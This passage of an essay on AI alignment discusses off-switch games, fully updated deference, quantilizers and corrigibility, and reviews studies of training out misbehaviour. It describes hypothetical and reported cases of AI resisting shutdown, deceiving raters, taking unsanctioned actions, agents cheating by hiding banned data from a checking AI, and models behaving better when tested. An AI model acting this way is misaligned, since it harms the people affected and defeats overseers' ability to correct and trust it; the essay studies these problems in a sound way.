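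These results are good evidence that reasons help a model apply its training to new cases, but weaker evidence that the model cares about those reasons. A model that had learned what sort of answer its developers admire would also do better after reading a long account of their principles, so the results fit Marks's concern about approval nearly as well as they fit the optimists' hopes. Most of the research also comes from AI companies or people connected with them, and uses artificial scenarios. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which presumably had training of this kind, still took most of the unsanctioned actions in UK AISI's cybersecurity challenge.

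There is less evidence about whether early dispositions survive later training. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AIs to the pretraining text of fairly small models, which reduced misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent. Post-training weakened the effect but didn't remove it. Anthropic also found that models that started out better stayed better during reinforcement learning, but this training aimed to make them harmless, whereas critics expect trouble from long training on difficult tasks.

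### Results that would favour each side

One useful experiment would be to train models of several sizes on feedback where what raters approve of always matches what people want, then test them on cases where the two differ and the model has no sign that anyone is watching. If larger models increasingly chose what people want, that would support Belrose and Pope. If they increasingly chose what raters approve of, Marks's worry would look justified, and it would seem much less important that models learn human concepts early.

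Another experiment would take a model that reliably respects people's wishes and train it with a very large amount of reinforcement learning on hard problems unrelated to morality. The optimists should expect its behaviour as an agent to stay about the same, while the critics should expect it to get worse even if the model still gives excellent answers to ethical questions. To test whether early concepts were responsible for any success, researchers could repeat the training with a model whose pretraining text contained much less about what people want. If that model learned to behave just as well from the same number of examples, the optimists would need another explanation.

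Good results would probably not reassure Soares, because none of these tests gives an AI a real chance to overpower humanity. He points out that Newton's mechanics passed every test for a long time but failed at very high energies, and he expects our first theory of how AIs think to fail in a similar way. Carlsmith places his hopes in AIs of more modest ability, which could do useful safety research before anyone built a superintelligence. We could learn a good deal from tests like these about whether to trust those AIs with that work.

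## What would repair each kind of failure?

A larger model trained on more text would probably fix the care home AI that overwrote satisfaction scores because it did not understand what a resident was. It would not fix the AI that knew residents hated sedation and sedated them anyway. A working off switch would stop either AI but would not make it any better at running the home.

| Failure | Remedy | What can remain |
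|---|---|---|
| Incomprehension | Better data and more capable models | The AI may use its understanding to mislead people |
| Partial understanding | Keep the AI unsure what people want, so that it learns from them | A flaw in how it learns |
| | Limit how hard it searches | The goal is still incomplete, and small risks add up |
| | Aim at what people would want on reflection | Nobody agrees on what counts as reflection |
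| Knowledge without motivation | Train better motives, and make the AI accept correction in case that fails | People still have to notice what is wrong |

### Better data can make a bad motive more dangerous

Training larger networks on more text has already fixed most failures to understand human values, at least in situations that somebody has described in writing. Closing the remaining gaps will take more training data, such as recordings from hospital wards and judgements from people in many more countries.

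But a system that models people better can also mislead them more effectively. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero* that training on human approval rewards deception when an AI can fool its raters. To fool them, the AI has to predict what they will notice.

Suppose an honest report of a bad week earns the care home AI nothing, a false report that staff believe earns 1 point, and a false report that they catch loses 1 point. If staff catch 90 of every 100 false reports from a crude system, it loses 80 points overall. A more capable system can account for which families visit on Sundays and what a believable run of scores looks like, so staff catch only 40 and it gains 20 points. The same scoring rule that discouraged lying now rewards it, so the people who check the AI have to improve along with it.

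### Keeping the AI unsure what people want

Partial understanding is most harmful when an AI is certain of an incomplete account of human values. In an *assistance game*, a person and an AI share a goal, but only the person knows what it is. The AI starts with many guesses about the goal and treats whatever the person does as evidence. Bensinger similarly suggests programming an AI to work out what people prefer and satisfy those preferences.

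In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used such a game to study when an AI would let somebody switch it off. The AI can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait for a human to decide whether to allow it. Suppose the care home AI is considering a new medication schedule. It thinks the schedule is worth +10 to the residents with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

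- If it acts immediately, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it lets a well-informed nurse decide, she allows the schedule when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6.

The AI therefore defers to the nurse. It would also defer if it were 90 per cent sure the schedule was good, since acting would be worth 7 and deferring 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, if the human decides rationally, an AI with this goal never has a reason to disable the switch, and has a positive reason to leave it alone whenever it thinks its action could turn out either good or bad.

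That reason gets weaker as the AI becomes more certain. At 99 per cent, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth only slightly more, at 9.9. If the nurse makes the wrong choice one time in ten, deferring drops to 8.89 and the AI acts without her. At the original odds, deferring to the same nurse is worth 4.6, which is still the best option. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when people aren't fully rational, an AI will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

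Sometimes the AI should overrule the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Designers also can't solve the problem by making an AI as unsure as possible about human values, because it would then be too unsure to do anything useful.

For years researchers could solve assistance games only in tiny artificial worlds. Laidlaw's team built an assistant that helps people build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible designs they have in mind. In one case it built the walls too high. When the person broke a single block, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks. With a simulated builder, it did 27 per cent of the construction and reduced the builder's actions from about 200 to 158. Real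 participants rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

The method depends on the AI having an accurate idea of how people behave. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) describes a robot that helps someone build one of two shapes from blocks. The robot assumes that people choose their moves as if they were working alone. At one point, a person who wants an L could equally well place the next block on top or at the side, while a person who wants the other shape has to place it at the side. Suppose the robot starts out 70 per cent sure that the person wants the L, and the person places the block at the side. That move is twice as likely if they want the other shape, but the robot is still 54 per cent sure of the L, so it finishes the L. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the L, a person who wants the other shape can't stop it.

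Lazarski and Fisac fix this for a limited class of games by having the robot treat each of the person's moves as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted the L could have made that clear by placing the block on top, so a block at the side suggests they want the other shape. The robot already had the right goal, to build whatever the person wanted, and only misinterpreted the person's behaviour.

### When the AI has nothing left to learn

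In the off-switch game, deferring is worth +6 because the nurse knows something the AI doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that she is the AI's only source of information. If the AI could learn about the residents in other ways, it might disable the switch, find out whether the schedule was good, and then decide for itself. Doing this would also be worth +6, and would be better than deferring to a nurse who sometimes made mistakes.

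MIRI's researchers call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. Once an AI has learned everything it can about what people want, it gains nothing by deferring to them. An AI that expects to reach that point also has a reason to resist being switched off now, so that it can finish learning and act on what it has learned.

This is harmless if the AI learns the right thing. But suppose the care home AI infers what residents want from how rarely they object. Sedated residents rarely object, so every week of sedation makes it more certain that they like being sedated. When the nurse reaches for the switch, the AI counts her protest as one piece of evidence against a thousand afternoons when no one objected. People could correct how the AI infers what residents want, but it has no more reason to allow this than any other change to its goal.

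Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. People argue that it should let them switch it off, because otherwise it will never be sure of the colour. The AI asks for their favourite colour, they answer "red", and it no longer needs them.

Stuart Russell, who helped develop assistance games, replied that such an AI must have started out certain that people wanted paperclips, and that nobody should build an AI that gives the truth a probability of zero. He also said that an AI would ask permission even to keep observing people if there was any chance that this would do harm. Yudkowsky answered that an AI could stop listening without being certain, as long as it expected that any further evidence would not be worth getting. Astral Codex Ten concludes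 that the dispute depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nothing will correct.

Russell is right that nobody should build an AI with such a model, but an ordinary programming mistake could produce one. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an older name for assistance games.) An AI chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which value is correct. In one AI out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the AI believes that the risky option is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky option whatever the human tells it. The AI is properly uncertain about which value is correct, but it has no doubts about the formula, which contains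 the mistake.

Russell also argued that an AI whose goal was 0.1 per cent off would still achieve at least 99.9 per cent of the possible value, far more than people could manage alone. That is true if the 0.1 per cent measures the value lost. But a small error in a learning rule or a formula can cause a much larger loss, as with the two population theories that differed by one number.

### Searching less hard

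If nobody can be sure the AI's goal is complete, designers can limit how hard it pursues that goal. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises a proposal by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher there, for an AI called a *quantilizer*. The quantilizer starts from a range of ordinary plans, such as those people would be likely to make, and ranks them by how well they serve its goal. It then picks one at random from the top few per cent instead of taking the best.

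Taylor proved a limit on the harm this can do. An AI that chooses from the top 10 per cent is at most ten times as likely to pick any given plan as somebody who chose at random from the whole range, so its expected harm is at most ten times as high. Suppose one in 10,000 of the plans that care home staff might suggest would be disastrous. If one of those plans scored highest, an AI that searched for the highest score would certainly pick it. The quantilizer would pick a disastrous plan at most one time in 1,000, even if all the disastrous plans were near the top of its ranking. This limit holds even if nobody knows what the goal has left out.

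But the risk accumulates. Over 1,000 such decisions, the chance of at least one disaster could be as high as 63 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent if the AI chose at random from the staff's plans. MIRI accepts that ordinary quantilizers do badly at repeated choices, and running a care home involves many. Making the AI less selective reduces the risk, but its plans are then little better than the staff's own.

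### Aiming at what people would want on reflection

An AI that perfectly learned what people want today would also learn their mistakes. A resident might refuse a hearing aid because she remembers older ones that whistled, but want one if she tried a modern model. Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, which is what people would want after ideal reflection, to deal with such cases.

But someone has to decide what counts as reflection. The resident may want to keep the hearing aid if she first spends a week hearing her grandchildren clearly, but she may not if she first spends a week with a friend who loves silence, even if nobody tells her anything false. A version of her that had reflected for a thousand years might want things that would horrify her now, and she would have no way to check whether the AI had predicted that version correctly.

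In his original essay on the idea, Yudkowsky wrote that what we want is the easiest part of the problem to explain. He compared it to explaining why you want to fly to London, which is much easier than explaining how a Boeing 747 works. Even a perfect description of what we want wouldn't give an AI any motive to pursue it.

### Accepting correction

Most remedies for partial understanding assume that designers can decide what an AI's goal refers to, but developers of language models can only train a network and hope it acquires the motive they intended. Training on written principles has reduced misconduct in tests, but nobody can yet confirm that it gives a model the right motives.

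This makes *corrigibility* attractive. A corrigible AI lets people stop, correct or retrain it whatever its other values are, so they can still fix the mistake if it has misunderstood them or acquired the wrong goal. Carey argues that a shutdown button should work when every other safeguard has failed, so it mustn't depend on the AI having learned the right values. An assistance game doesn't meet this standard, because the AI accepts correction only while it expects to learn something useful.

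Carey lists four requirements from earlier work by Soares and colleagues. The AI should shut down when somebody presses the shutdown button. It should have no incentive to press the button itself or to stop anyone else from pressing it. Any AIs it builds should also obey shutdown commands.

It is hard to meet all of these at once. In Carey's example with the mistyped sign, the obvious repair is to program the AI to obey every shutdown order. The human can then tell it to take the safe option and shut it down if it disobeys, which restores an expected value of 0.9. But the AI will avoid the button if it can reach its goal another way. A large reward for shutting down makes even a healthy AI shut itself down. The designers might instead set the reward to exactly what the AI expects to gain by continuing. The AI then obeys if avoiding the button is even slightly worse for its goal, but disobeys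 if avoiding it is slightly better, for example because it can use the button's parts for something else.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves more generally that if an AI maximises a single reward and might be able to tamper with it, no choice of reward can guarantee that the AI meets all the requirements. The paper's solution is to give the AI several separate objectives in strict order of priority. The AI would then choose a plan that keeps the off switch working over one that doesn't, however much comfort the other plan provides.

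That solution also needs designers who can write objectives into an AI. With a language model, they would have to train it to put correction first, and that training could fail in the same ways as any other. Carlsmith's point about refusing to go rogue still makes corrigibility look like an easier target than all of human values. But corrigibility only helps if someone notices the problem and wants to fix it. An operator who privately prefers silent wards would never press the button, and a perfectly corrigible AI would keep sedating residents for him.

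### What automated researchers repaired

In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reported a study of how well AI can help repair a model's conduct through training. In the study, which came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of small open models. The ten included flattery, deception, reward hacking, seeking power, revealing private information and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each one, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading the research literature, proposing and trying training methods, and sharing their results.

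The researchers measured each failure with three to five public tests and calculated how far the training had closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. All ten also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. They mostly still worked in conversations where another AI invented new ways to tempt the model, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

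The repairs may have made the models worse at following instructions. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Those drops were within the margin of error, so the check ruled out a severe loss of ability but not a moderate one.

In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. It closed 65 per cent of the gap in about 60 hours. The released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 per cent.

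These tests measure behaviour. The deception tests come closest to testing for knowledge without motivation, because they penalise a model for stating something it knows to be false. A model that stops doing this has closed a gap between what it knows and what it says. Its score would rise whether it had come to value honesty or had learned that its trainers mark down false answers given under pressure. The unfamiliar tests make it less likely that the model learned only a narrow trick, but they don't show which motive it has.

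The training methods suggest that the models weren't simply ignorant. About three-quarters of the methods trained the model on its own answers, and the rules forbade copying from a stronger AI. Nearly all the methods for reducing flattery, for example, used answers the model had given when it wasn't flattering anyone. The model could already produce the better answer, and training made it do so more often.

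The automated researchers had a similar failing. Chen and colleagues found attempts to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases. Most of these agents reran the same method to try for a lucky score, but some planned to disguise banned training data from the AI that checked their proposals, so they almost certainly knew the rule. None of the methods the study reported came from these attempts.

The researchers didn't test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is where critics expect good dispositions to fail. Good results in an audit also don't guarantee good conduct elsewhere. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models and admitted that its pre-release audits hadn't revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added a test in which the model faces a hacking challenge with no permitted solution. This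 test comes closer to measuring motives, because the model can succeed only by doing something it knows people have ruled out. But a model that recognises the test may still behave better than it would elsewhere.
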